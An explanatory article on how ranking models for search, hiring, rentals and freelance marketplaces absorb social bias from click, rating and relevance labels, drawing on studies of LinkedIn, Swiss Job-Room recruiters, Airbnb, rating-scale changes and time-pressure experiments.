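# How search and recommendation models learn social bias from clicks, ratings and relevance judgments

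## How do clicks, ratings and relevance judgments become training labels?

Search engines, social media feeds, job sites and online marketplaces hold far more items than anyone will look at, so they use a ranker, a model that scores every item for a query or a user and sorts the items by score. Engineers almost always fit the scoring rule to records of how people responded to earlier lists, instead of writing it by hand. Each record has a label, which is the outcome the model has to predict, such as a click, a star rating or a relevance grade.

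The people behind those records may have treated equally good candidates, authors or sellers differently because of race, gender or religion, which is called societal bias. Where this bias affected what people clicked or how they rated, it is now part of the labels, and a ranker that predicts the labels well will reproduce it. An employer's search for staff on LinkedIn shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. LinkedIn's engineers have published a good deal about how their search system works.

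### From a search to a training record

*Towards Deep and Representation Learning for Talent Search at LinkedIn* (Ramanath, Inan and colleagues, 2018) describes how search worked at the time in LinkedIn Recruiter, a paid tool for finding candidates. When a recruiter typed "software engineer" and "machine learning", the software matched the words to standard job titles and skills, selected a few thousand people from more than 500 million members, and scored each of them. The first page showed the top 25. The recruiter could open a person's profile, bookmark it, save it to a hiring project or send the person a message, with each action showing more interest than the one before.

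Engineers then turn these actions into numbers. For a related tool, Ha-Thuc, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example*, gave a candidate a label of 5 if the recruiter sent them a message, 2 if the recruiter only clicked their profile, and 0 if the recruiter skipped them. They reasoned that recruiters pay for messages, so a message is strong evidence of a good match. Each search produces a small table with one row per candidate, containing the label and some facts about the query, the recruiter and the candidate. Engineers refit the ranker on many such tables. The next recruiter who types the same words gets a somewhat different list and acts on it.

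Teams choose these numbers differently. Ramanath and colleagues used a label of 1 only if the candidate received a message and replied positively, since a match needs interest on both sides. Under that rule, a candidate who ignored the message gets the same 0 as a candidate the recruiter never wrote to. For a more recent LinkedIn model, described in *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) also drew their negative examples from pairs of recruiter and candidate with no reply. Their training set had 84 million examples.

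A 0 is therefore ambiguous, because the training table doesn't record the reason for it. The candidate may have been a poor fit, appeared too far down the page, not been looking for work, or had a name that put the recruiter off. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring systems, argues more generally that a reported gain in ranking accuracy is hard to interpret unless the developers disclose what they counted as a negative.

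### Three kinds of label

Everything in the recruiter's table is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and messages that a site records without asking for an opinion. It is the most widely used kind of feedback because it is plentiful and costs almost nothing to collect.

Explicit feedback is an opinion the user states deliberately. On a freelance marketplace, an employer might give a worker four stars out of five after a job, and a ranker can learn to predict that rating. Ratings look like a cleaner signal than clicks because the employer stopped to think about them, but they are scarcer and exist only for workers who have been hired.

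For a relevance judgment, a paid rater reads a query and a document and grades how well the document answers the query. A common scale runs from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect answer), though many teams use 0 to 4. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) lists problems with these grades besides their cost. Nobody can grade every document, so raters see only a pool of promising ones, and engineers usually treat the rest as irrelevant. Raters also have to guess what different people wanted when they typed the same query, whereas users who click know what they wanted.

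Language models now do much of this grading. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared rankers trained on clicks from Chinese search engines with rankers trained on a language model's grades. Those trained on clicks did better on frequent queries, while those trained on grades did better on moderately frequent and rare ones. The rankers trained on clicks also made more use of signals about the page itself, such as its authority, while those trained on grades relied more on whether the text matched the query.

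Current systems often combine relevance judgments with logged behavior. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's current job search and people search, in which a language model grades results from 0 to 4 and a second model learns from logged actions such as connecting, following and messaging. A third, much smaller model learns to imitate both and does the live ranking. Small sites may have no useful logs. For them, *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) proposes training a candidate ranker on a language model's grades alone.

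### Fitting a ranker to the labels

The simplest way to train is item by item. The model outputs a probability that a candidate's label is 1, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If a candidate accepted a message, for example, the penalty is 0.22 for a model that had put the chance at 0.8 and 1.61 for one that had put it at 0.2. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total penalty over millions of rows.

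Because only the order of the results matters, engineers also train models on pairs of candidates from the same search, one with a positive label and one without. They penalise the model unless the candidate with the positive label scores higher by some margin. In the version that Ramanath and colleagues chose, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d), where d is the positive candidate's score minus the other's. A lead of 0.3 gives a penalty of 0.7, and a lead of 1 or more gives no penalty. This penalty has no term for why the recruiter preferred one candidate to the other.

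A social media feed has to weigh several behaviours, because the same post can attract replies, likes and reposts at different rates. Twitter revealed its formula for this when it published its ranking code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains the core of the formula, which multiplies the predicted probability of each behaviour by a weight and adds the results. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5.

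An irritating post with a 2% chance of a reply, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 10% chance of a like would score 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. A pleasant post with chances of 0.5%, 3% and 30% would score about 0.25 and rank below it. In August 2026 the company, by then called X, published new weights that cut the weight for replies from 13.5 to 5.0. With that change alone, the irritating post drops to 0.16 and the pleasant one to about 0.21, so they swap places even though users behave the same way.

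(LinkedIn uses weights too, but in training. For job search, Borisyuk and colleagues gave clicks and applications 0.4 each in the total penalty and split the remaining 0.2 among three other actions.)

Engineers usually check a trained ranker with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which compares its order with the best possible one. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the standard form, which divides each item's grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the same sum for the ideal order. If three candidates have grades of 3, 2 and 0, the sum for the ideal order is 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26. If the ranker puts the best candidate last, in the order 2, 0, 3, the sum is 2 + 0 + 1.5 = 3.5, and the NDCG is 3.5/4.26, or 0.82. A score of 1 means the order is perfect according to the labels.

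### A click needs two things

Most methods for learning from clicks start from the examination hypothesis: a person clicks on an item only if they look at it and also find it attractive. The simplest model based on it, as Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, write it, is a product of two probabilities:

P(click) = P(someone examines this position) × P(the item attracts, given the query)

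The first factor falls quickly down the page, so an item near the top collects more clicks than an equally attractive one lower down. This effect is called position bias. Borisyuk and colleagues raised the AUROC of their click predictions from 0.670 to 0.710 just by letting the predictions depend on the job advert's rank. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random clicked item above a random unclicked one.

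Inverse propensity scoring corrects for position bias by dividing each click by its propensity, the probability that someone examines the item. Suppose that in a thousand searches, candidate A always appears first, where 90% of recruiters look, and candidate B always appears fourth, where 30% look. Half of the recruiters who see a candidate click on that candidate. A gets 450 clicks and B gets 150, so a ranker trained on the raw clicks would learn that A is three times as good. Dividing by the propensities gives A 450/0.9 = 500 and B 150/0.3 = 500, which is correct because recruiters who saw the candidates clicked on them equally often.

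Joachims and colleagues proved that weighting each click by 1/p, where p is the probability that people examine the item, corrects on average for unequal examination across a whole ranking. The method doesn't have to interpret missing clicks, which are ambiguous. It does need every relevant item to have some chance of being examined, because weighting can't correct for an item that nobody saw. It can also be noisy, because a single click at a position that 2% of people examine counts as fifty clicks.

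Engineers estimate propensities, or how likely people are to examine each position, by experiment. Joachims and colleagues moved results at random to the top position in a small pilot and measured how the clicks changed. If the same results attract three times as many clicks at the top as in fourth place, people examine the top position three times as often as the fourth. Ha-Thuc and colleagues avoided estimating propensities. For two weeks, they shuffled the top 100 candidates in a share of searches so that no candidate had a systematic advantage, and took their labels from those searches.

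Exposure, the share of users' attention that an item or a group gets from its places in the ranking, is based on the same fall in attention. Researchers do not agree on one formula, but a popular choice is the logarithm from NDCG, which gives the first four positions weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy example of four job applicants from two groups, squares and circles, ranked in the order square, circle, circle, square. With those weights, the squares get 1.43 out of 2.56, or 56% of the exposure, and the circles get 44%. This split is fairly even and the two groups are equally relevant on average, but the employers think squares are more suitable for this type of job, so the squares get more of the clicks.

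### What the correction leaves in place

Position bias is one of several statistical biases in feedback. Gong, Ai and colleagues name two more in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026). Selection bias arises because people can choose only from what the site showed them, and trust bias arises because they click on a top result partly because it is at the top. Popularity has a similar effect over time, as items with many past clicks attract more. LinkedIn's recruiter search used a candidate's past click rate as an input, and Ha-Thuc and colleagues found it was among the five inputs that correlated best with the labels.

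Effects such as position bias come from the list and how people read it. If the top candidate swaps places with another, the other gains the advantage of the top position, but any societal bias stays with each candidate wherever they are ranked. Zehlike and colleagues make a similar distinction between "technical" bias, which includes effects such as position, and "pre-existing" bias, which originates in society and would exist without any algorithm.

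Candidates A and B from the earlier example are equally good. If B's name marks a group that some recruiters distrust, and three in ten of those who would otherwise have clicked on B skip B instead, B gets 105 clicks rather than 150. Inverse propensity scoring adjusts this to 105/0.3 = 350, compared with 500 for A. The adjustment removes the position bias but none of the prejudice, although engineers have good reason to call the result unbiased.

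The method is working as intended here. Joachims and colleagues explicitly aim to recover each user's own, private assessment of relevance, so if a recruiter's assessment includes a discount for B's name, 350 is the correct answer. A better experiment wouldn't separate that discount from a real lack of skill, because shuffling reveals only effects that vary with position, and both would follow B around the page. The clicks would look the same whether B was less suitable or was suitable but undervalued by recruiters.

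Research on such corrections, known as unbiased learning to rank, still mostly addresses statistical biases. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, account for some people reading further down the page than others, but assume that everyone judges a given document the same way. Gong and colleagues address position and trust bias together, and their baseline correction holds only if clicks reflect relevance once an item is on screen. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis estimate the uncertainty of each factor in the click model, but the factors are still position and relevance. They also note that some researchers call relevance "attractiveness" or "preference". Those terms may be close enough in meaning when people are looking for a web page on a neutral topic, but the differences between them account for most of the problem when the items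 being ranked are people.

Vardasbi and colleagues are an exception. They assume that position bias and trust bias have already been corrected, and they include what they call group membership bias in the attractiveness factor, as a multiplier for each group (0.7 for B's group in the example above).

### Did, wants, is relevant

A label records something a person did, such as clicking, giving four stars or entering a relevance grade of 2. People also use it to stand for what the user wants or what is relevant, but both of these have to be inferred. Bias is a gap between the label and what the user wants, or between the label and what is relevant.

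Relevance grades and people's actions can differ widely. Borisyuk and colleagues tested how well a model trained only on relevance grades could predict what members do in people search. For messages, its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance. A model trained on logged actions, given the same query and profile, reached 0.83. Part of the difference is probably that search results have already been filtered for relevance, so their grades vary little. Still, relevance as the grader understands it explains little of why people message one person on the list and not another.

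When a feed promotes irritating posts, what users do can differ from what they want. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes research that found X's feed put engagement above everything else. A reply counts as engagement whether or not the person replying was glad to have seen the post.

The prejudiced recruiter is an awkward case because the label may match what the recruiter wants but not the candidate's relevance. Calling that label biased assumes that a candidate's suitability for a job doesn't depend on who is hiring. Most people believe this about jobs and university places. Vardasbi and colleagues limit their concept of group bias to such settings. They exclude the search for a roommate, for example, because relevance there is whatever the person searching takes it to be.

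## Do clicks, choices and star ratings treat equally good people unequally?

A gap in clicks or stars between groups doesn't by itself show that real recruiters, hosts and customers are prejudiced like the hypothetical recruiter above, because it can have other causes. One group may do better work. Recruiters may see something in a profile that is missing from the researchers' data. Or one group may have ranked higher in earlier lists, and so have more reviews and a longer work history.

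Researchers traditionally get around this by inventing the candidates. They send employers fictitious CVs that differ only in, say, the applicant's name, and count the invitations to interview. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on gender bias in recruiting, cites multiple studies in which recruiters judged otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the applicant's group. But these experiments are expensive, interfere with real hiring, and usually cover only a few occupations. They also measure invitations to interview, which differ somewhat from the clicks a ranker learns from.

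### Recruiters on a Swiss job site

Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler (2021), in *How clicks on a job platform can reveal gender, ethnic, and racial bias*, describe their *Nature* study, which used the clicks themselves. The Swiss government gave them anonymised records from Job-Room, the public employment service's recruitment site. A recruiter there enters criteria such as occupation and location, gets a list of matching jobseekers, opens some of their profiles, and clicks a contact button to invite someone to interview. LinkedIn makes its labels from much the same actions.

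The Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites* reports that recruiters ran over 450,000 searches during ten months of 2017. The searches listed 16.9 million profiles, counting people each time they appeared, and recruiters opened 3.4 million of them.

A recruiter who has never met the candidates can react only to what is on the screen, and the researchers had all of that information. Most of it, such as years of experience, qualifications, languages and driving licences, was in tables and so was easy to put into a regression. A regression estimates how much each characteristic changes the chance of contact when the others stay the same. Combinations of characteristics are harder to include because there are thousands of possible pairs. For instance, good German may matter more for someone without a Swiss diploma.

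Kopp (2024), in *Do Recruiters Penalize Men Who Prefer Low Hours?*, reused the data and the approach, and explains how machine learning selects the combinations. The method, the lasso, fits a regression but penalises each coefficient for its size, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves the ones that predict well. Kopp used it to find the combinations that predict contact, and then those that predict gender or desired working hours, the characteristics he was studying. He kept the terms selected for either purpose, 2,307 of a possible 6,768. If he had selected only on contact, the lasso could have dropped a combination that affects contact slightly but is much more common in one group, and the regression would have wrongly attributed its effect to group membership.

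The regression also has a separate constant for every search, so it compares people only with others on the same list, whom the same recruiter was considering for the same kind of job.

Kopp tested whether recruiters reacted only to what they could see. The unemployment register records each person's age and last wage, which Job-Room didn't display. Employers would presumably care about both, but neither had a significant effect on contact. If recruiters had some other way of learning about a candidate's quality, the last wage should have predicted contact. Work experience and the origin of a person's qualifications, which appear on the full profile but not in the list, also had no significant effect on which profiles recruiters opened.

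Earlier exposure isn't a likely explanation either, because Job-Room's lists followed no fixed ranking rule and Kopp controlled for each person's place on the list.

### How large the gap was, and where it arose

Hangartner and colleagues found that recruiters were on average 6.5% less likely to contact immigrants than otherwise identical Swiss jobseekers. According to Swissinfo's *Foreigners face discrimination in online recruitment, study confirms*, the gap ranged from 4% to 19% across groups and was especially large for people from the Balkans, Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

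Vardasbi and colleagues' multiplier for group membership bias, often written β and called the group propensity, can express this gap. If the whole gap is bias, a 6.5% gap means a β of about 0.94, and β for the separate groups ranges from 0.96 down to 0.81. The invented recruiters in the previous section had a β of 0.7, a stronger bias than any of these.

The ethnic gap arose after recruiters opened a profile. The results list showed a person's gender, canton, desired hours, availability and additional skills, but not their name or nationality, so recruiters could infer little about ethnicity from it. The full profile showed all recruiters the candidate's languages. Registered private agencies, which ran 73% of the searches, could also see nationality and, if the jobseeker had agreed, the name. Hangartner and colleagues therefore measured the ethnic gap in the chance of contact among profiles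 that recruiters had opened.

*Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021), a press release from the London School of Economics, reports that recruiters spent about nine seconds on the average profile, with only very small differences between minority and majority candidates. Judging by viewing time, recruiters apparently read both groups' profiles, rather than skipping those with foreign names, and then contacted minority candidates less often.

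*Notes on Racial bias in online recruitment platforms* (2022), a critique of the study, argues that viewing time is a poor measure because a recruiter may open many profiles at once or leave a page open while doing something else. That's true, but these habits affect all groups, and the noise should mostly average out over three million profile views. Because of these habits, though, the times can't show how carefully anyone was reading.

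A site could train on either viewing time or contacts, and the choice of label matters. On Job-Room, viewing time showed almost none of the ethnic gap found in contacts, even though both came from the same recruiters looking at the same profiles.

The gap also varied over the day. It was up to 20% larger just before lunch and at the end of the afternoon, when recruiters spent less time on every profile. (That is 20% of the gap, so 6.5% would become about 7.8%.)

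The researchers linked the clicks to the unemployment register and found that each contact raised a person's chance of finding a job within three months by 2%.

### Gender depends on the job

The average gender gap was close to zero, but the gap varied widely between occupations. In the five occupations with the lowest share of women, recruiters were 7% less likely to contact a woman than an equally qualified man. In the five with the highest share, they were 13% more likely to contact the woman, or about 12% less likely to contact the man. The most extreme case was skilled forestry, fishery and hunting work, where women faced a 50% penalty.

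A single β for women would therefore be close to 1 and would miss the differences between occupations. Any correction for gender would need a separate value for each occupation, and in some occupations men would have the reduced labels.

Gender is visible in the results list, so recruiters could act on it both when choosing which profiles to open and when deciding whom to contact. Hangartner and colleagues measured the occupational differences across all listed profiles, so their measure combines the two decisions.

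Kopp also found that men who wanted part-time work got 22% fewer contacts than otherwise identical men on the same list who wanted full-time work. For women, the difference was 10%. When recruiters searched specifically for part-time workers, they were 12% more likely to contact women than men.

He also had an unusually good way to rule out hidden differences between people. Some 3,900 jobseekers changed their desired hours during the study, so he could compare the same person's contact rate before and after, while their education and past work stayed mostly the same. The results were very similar, and men again lost more than women except when they asked for very short hours.

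### Identical on the screen

The Swiss design is a very good test of whether recruiters treated candidates differently when they had the same information about them. It doesn't show whether the candidates were equally good at the job, because nobody measured their performance at work.

The difference matters because recruiters could have been guessing, perhaps suspecting that a foreign jobseeker's written German was weaker than the profile claimed. Economists call it statistical discrimination when people use a group's average to fill in what they don't know about an individual. If the guesses were right on average, part of the 6.5% would reflect relevance and the true β would be closer to 1.

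Kopp looked at characteristics that recruiters couldn't see but that probably relate to productivity, and found no sign that people seeking part-time work, or the men among them, were worse candidates. The extra penalty for men seeking part-time work was also larger in regions with more traditional views on gender, which suggests that recruiters relied on stereotypes rather than accurate guesses about productivity.

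The evidence for ethnicity is less direct. The same recruiter discriminated more at noon than at ten, which is hard to explain by a fixed and accurate belief about immigrants' skills, though a recruiter in a hurry might rely more on such a belief. Even an accurate belief about a group gives many of its members the wrong label, because a candidate with excellent German is marked down as much as everyone else in the group.

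The controls could also make the gap look too small. If employers discriminated against someone earlier in their career, that person may have less experience to list. The regression treats the missing experience as a legitimate reason for fewer contacts, so the study measures only the bias that recruiters added to the earlier discrimination.

The numbers come from one Swiss site with few managerial jobs, so they may not apply to LinkedIn. But the study provides about the strongest evidence observational data can give that people in one group can get fewer contact clicks than equally good candidates in another.

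### Guests and hosts

Hosts on Airbnb, the short-term rental site, also choose between strangers. Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) gives the share of US guests who got the place they tried to reserve, by perceived race. In 2021 it was 91.4% for guests perceived to be Black and 94.1% for guests perceived to be white. By 2023 the figures had risen to 94.8% and 96.2%.

Black guests failed to get their booking 46% more often than white guests in 2021 and 37% more often in 2023. The gaps in success rates look small because nearly everyone succeeds. The totals include Instant Book reservations, which don't need the host's approval, so the gap is probably wider among bookings that do. However, some failures are requests that the host never answered, not ones the host refused.

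Airbnb published raw rates and, unlike the Swiss researchers, did not compare guests who were otherwise alike. It did find that Black and Latino guests were less likely to have reviews from earlier hosts, and guests with reviews book more easily. Some of the gap may therefore come from missing reviews rather than from how hosts reacted to race.

Comparing only guests with the same number of reviews could remove part of the bias the comparison is supposed to measure. Guests get reviews by staying somewhere, and for that an earlier host usually had to accept them. If those hosts discriminated, adjusting for review counts would hide some of the effect. The raw gap may overstate discrimination by today's hosts, while the adjusted gap may understate discrimination by hosts over time. Booking labels reflect both today's hosts' decisions and the effects of earlier ones.

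To remove one obvious cue, Airbnb has since about 2018 shown hosts a guest's photo only after they accept the booking. Airbnb says this reduced the gap slightly. The 2021 gap, estimated from a random sample of 750,000 requests, remained after that change.

### Stars and thumbs

Explicit feedback such as star ratings might be fairer than clicks, because a customer who rates a plumber has seen the work and has less need to guess from a name or a face.

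Botelho, Jun, Humes and DeCelles tested star ratings for racial bias in a 2025 *Nature* study, using records from a home-services platform in the United States and Canada. The data covered 100,759 completed jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. White workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers 4.72. White workers were also 3.5 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to get five stars.

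A difference of 0.07 stars matters because about 85% of customers gave five stars, leaving only small differences between workers' ratings. The platform used ratings to calculate pay. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports that non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

The platform then replaced the stars with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without advance notice. Afterwards, 95.9% of white workers' ratings and 95.4% of non-white workers' ratings were positive, and the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income. Rice Business reports this result only for new workers, who presumably had no star ratings from the old system.

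The researchers' explanation is that a customer with a mild bias can give four stars instead of five and still feel generous, but would find it hard to justify a thumbs-down for good work. The averages suggest that this explanation isn't quite complete. If bias had only turned fives into fours, white workers' lead would be about 0.04 stars at most. The actual lead is larger, so some customers must have marked non-white workers down further, unless the two figures were adjusted differently.

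Workers don't become better or worse at their jobs when a website suddenly changes its rating form, so the change in the ratings must come from the form. This doesn't prove that the original gap was bias, because a coarse scale hides small real differences as well as small prejudices. If white workers had really been slightly more punctual, customers could have recorded that with a five instead of a four. On the new scale, both workers would get a thumbs-up, and the gap would disappear.

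To test this, the researchers ran experiments in which participants rated identical work by white or non-white workers. Participants who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality, an attitude the researchers call modern racism, were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale. Their attitudes made less difference when they rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because the work was the same, its quality can't explain the result, so bias is the best explanation for at least part of the gap on the platform. All the workers were men, so the findings may not apply to women.

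### TaskRabbit and Fiverr

Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings don't always remove the racial gap. TaskRabbit, a site for household jobs, already used them when Hannák, Wagner and colleagues collected its workers' profiles in 2015 for *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*. Black workers still had worse ratings than white workers with similar experience and activity on the site. The difference was tiny, with an average of 97% positive against 98%, but statistically significant.

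On Fiverr, where people sell services such as logo design and translation, Black workers averaged 3.0 stars and white workers 3.3. This gap looks much bigger than the one on the home-services platform, but the averages apparently count workers with no ratings as zeros. The median for workers without a profile picture was 0, even though Fiverr's scale runs from 1 to 5. Part of the gap may therefore exist because more Black workers had no ratings, not because customers gave them fewer stars.

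Customers also left fewer reviews for some groups. Black workers on Fiverr had 38% fewer reviews than white workers after adjustment for factors such as membership length and response time, and women on TaskRabbit had 10% fewer than comparable men. But Hannák and colleagues couldn't see how many customers had looked at each worker. On TaskRabbit, Black men and white women tended to appear lower in the search results, so unequal exposure earlier on could explain some of the difference in reviews. Exposure is a weaker explanation for the ratings, since customers give those after hiring someone.

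Hannák and colleagues describe all of this as correlation. They controlled for what they could collect from the site, but unlike the Swiss researchers, they couldn't compare candidates shown to the same customer, and they had no independent measure of how good the work was. Women had higher ratings than men on Fiverr, but there was no significant gender difference on TaskRabbit.

### Two ratings for the same job

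Bairathi, Lambrecht and Zhang (2023), in *Gender disparity in online reputation*, studied a freelance platform that asks customers for two ratings after each job, a public one that appears on the site and a private one that neither the freelancer nor other customers see. They treated the private rating as the customer's real opinion and used it as a substitute for a measure of quality.

Among freelancers with the same private rating, men got higher public ratings than women. Bairathi and colleagues propose that customers expected men to be more confrontational about criticism and so were more careful not to offend them. The gap in public ratings was largest for customers from countries with more gender inequality and in types of work with few women.

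If that's right, the women's public ratings may have been more accurate than the men's, and the bias may have been that men got stars they didn't deserve. This makes no difference to a ranker, because it sorts people by comparing them.

Comparing public and private ratings accounts well for differences in quality, as long as those differences affected customers' satisfaction. It can't detect a prejudice that affects both ratings equally. A customer who sincerely thinks less of a woman's work will also mark her down in private, and her lower ratings will look like a difference in quality.

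### When the work is identical

Experiments can hold the work constant, but their results disagree. GroupLens' *Simulation experiments on the absence of ratings bias in reputation systems* describes a study on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants rated a simulated gig worker's critiques of a piece of writing, and the researchers assigned the worker's race and gender at random. The researchers expected to find bias but found no statistically significant evidence of it. Participants reliably rated poor work below good work, so they weren't just clicking through.

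There are at least two ways to reconcile this with the home-services study. Botelho and his colleagues point out that people who know they are in a study may behave better than they do as customers, and that small samples miss small effects. If 85% of ratings are five stars, an experiment needs roughly 1,600 ratings per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.5 percentage points. Alternatively, there may have been no bias to find, and bias in ratings may depend on the platform, the kind of work and who the customers are.

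Hiring experiments also give mixed results. Zheng (2025), in *Unmasking Hiring Bias*, used a language model to write pairs of nearly identical freelancer profiles and asked people on Mechanical Turk which of the two they would hire. They chose an American man over an Indian man 61% of the time, and an American woman over an Indian woman 55% of the time. They showed no significant preference between men and women from the same country.

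Yet on Freelancer.com, the real marketplace where the material for these profiles came from, women were more likely than men to get less than five stars. Zheng's analysis of the ratings accounts for country and gender but not for the kind of work or its price, so it is much weaker evidence of bias than the experiment. Still, hires and ratings are different labels, and a group that does well on one may not do well on the other.

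In another simulation, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (*Race, Gender and Beauty*, 2020) asked participants to hire workers for a maths-heavy task. The participants were biased against Black workers and favoured Asian workers, women and people they found attractive. A stereotype about who is good at maths might explain the preference for Asian workers, but it would hardly predict a preference for women.

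## Do quick reactions teach a model more bias than considered choices?

The Swiss recruiters discriminated more when they were in a hurry. If other people do the same, the labels a site collects most easily may also be its most biased, because people like, skip and scroll past things with hardly any thought. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied this idea in *Automating Automaticity*. They had people choose films, some of them under time pressure, trained models on the choices, and then looked for a similar pattern on Facebook.

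The researchers start from psychologists' distinction between quick, automatic decisions and slow, deliberate ones. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study gives the example of a breakfast buffet, where someone may take a doughnut without thinking but a banana after a moment's thought. Prejudice may work in a similar way. *Human Connections and Algorithmic Biases*, an earlier set of slides by Agan, Davenport and colleagues, cites a 1974 experiment by Word, Zanna and Cooper in which white participants interviewed white and Black job applicants. The interviewers showed more racial bias in their behaviour, such as how far away they sat and how long they talked, than in the attitudes they expressed. A model trained on behaviour like this could learn more prejudice than people would endorse.

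### A formula for hurried clicks

Agan and colleagues divide people into the user's own group, who share the user's race, gender or religion, and the out-group, who don't. An item gives the user some utility u, meaning how much the user would want it on reflection. The user then clicks with probability

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b·g)))

where g is 1 if the item comes from the out-group and 0 if it comes from the own group, and b is the user's bias. The formula uses the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 73%. The key assumption is that b is larger when people decide quickly.

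Suppose a user would enjoy two posts equally, with u = 1, and clicks the own-group post 73% of the time. If b is 0.2 when the user decides slowly and 0.5 when the user decides quickly, the user clicks the out-group post 69% of the time when deciding slowly and 62% when deciding quickly. A ranker trained only on these clicks will place the out-group post lower in both cases, but further down if it learned from the quick clicks.

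The formula is flawed because b lowers clicks on out-group items only when u is positive. Most items in a list get clicks well under half the time, which means u is negative on the logistic curve. With u = −1.5, an own-group item gets a click 18% of the time, about the rate in the film experiments. A bias of 0.2 shrinks −1.5 to −1.2 and raises the out-group item's rate to 23%. Subtracting the bias from the utility, instead of multiplying, would fix this and give 15%. Vardasbi and colleagues' group propensity, β, avoids the problem because it multiplies the click probability, which can't be negative. The flaw doesn't affect the experiments, since their analysis doesn't use the formula.

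Calling the slow choice the user's preference is also an assumption. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know what someone truly wants, and that slow choices can be prejudiced too. They study the extra prejudice that comes from haste. Davenport (2022), whose *Essays on Imperfect Humans and Imperfect Algorithms* contains an earlier version of the study, points out that data from one setting can't reveal this extra prejudice. A user who clicks fewer out-group posts may simply like those posts less. Separating the effect of haste from preference requires comparing fast choices with slow ones, or choices with stated opinions.

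### Choosing films against the clock

To compare fast and slow choices, the researchers asked online participants each to choose four films from a list of 42. The films appeared three at a time, each with a real review and the name of a supposed recommender, as in "Amanda A. recommends". Participants knew they would get a link to watch one of their choices, and 72% later clicked it. The names signalled race and gender, and the researchers assigned them to films at random, so a recommender's group was unrelated to the film's quality.

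Roughly half the participants had five minutes and were told that this was not much time. Their countdown clock showed milliseconds. The rest had fifteen minutes, were told that this was plenty, and saw a calmer clock.

The first experiment had 981 participants, in a sample meant to match the racial make-up of the United States. Unrushed participants chose own-group recommendations 1.4 percentage points more often than out-group ones, and rushed participants 3.1 points more often. These gaps correspond to a group propensity (β) of about 0.93 without time pressure and 0.85 with it. In the paper's own regression, the unrushed gap is only 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant, and the rushed gap is about 3.0. The same regression shows that time pressure cut the rate at which participants chose out-group recommendations from 18.2% to 16.4% and barely changed the rate for own-group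 ones.

The time pressure was quite mild. Rushed participants took 3.8 minutes on average, so most finished with time to spare, and unrushed participants took only 5.7 of their fifteen minutes. The experiment therefore compares people who felt hurried with people who didn't. By comparison, reacting to a post on a phone takes a second or two.

Agan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 753 white men to make the groups easier to define. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it. Neither advantage is statistically significant, and the small difference between them is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

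A broad definition of "own group" may have contributed to this. A recommender counted as own-group if they shared the participant's race *or* gender, so Jamal F. counted as own-group for a white man. About 85% of the recommendations that the white men saw were own-group. Their out-group consisted only of women with Black or Hispanic names, so any reluctance to follow a Black man's advice would have made the measured gap smaller.

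A rough average of the two experiments, weighted by their precision, suggests that time pressure widened the gap by about 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.8. The theory predicts an increase, but the margin of error includes zero. Almost all the evidence that hurrying made these choices more biased comes from the first experiment.

### Models trained on the choices

To see what a ranker would learn, the researchers trained two models for each experiment, one on data from 70% of the rushed participants and the other on data from 70% of the unrushed ones. Both models ranked films for the same remaining participants, so any difference between the rankings had to come from the training data. The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a series of simple questions about the data. The models used ten inputs, including the film's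 rating, whether it was in the user's favourite genre, and the race and gender of both the user and the recommender.

| Participants | Condition | Own-group lead in choices (points) | Own-group lead in the model's ranking (places) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 981 people | Unrushed | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 981 people | Rushed | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 753 white men | Unrushed | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 753 white men | Rushed | 0.5 | 3.3 |

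All four models favoured the in-group, and in both experiments the model trained on rushed choices did so more strongly. In the paper, models trained on unrushed choices also ranked out-group recommendations significantly lower, so time pressure increased the bias rather than creating it. In their earlier slides, the researchers had reported this drop only for models trained on rushed choices.

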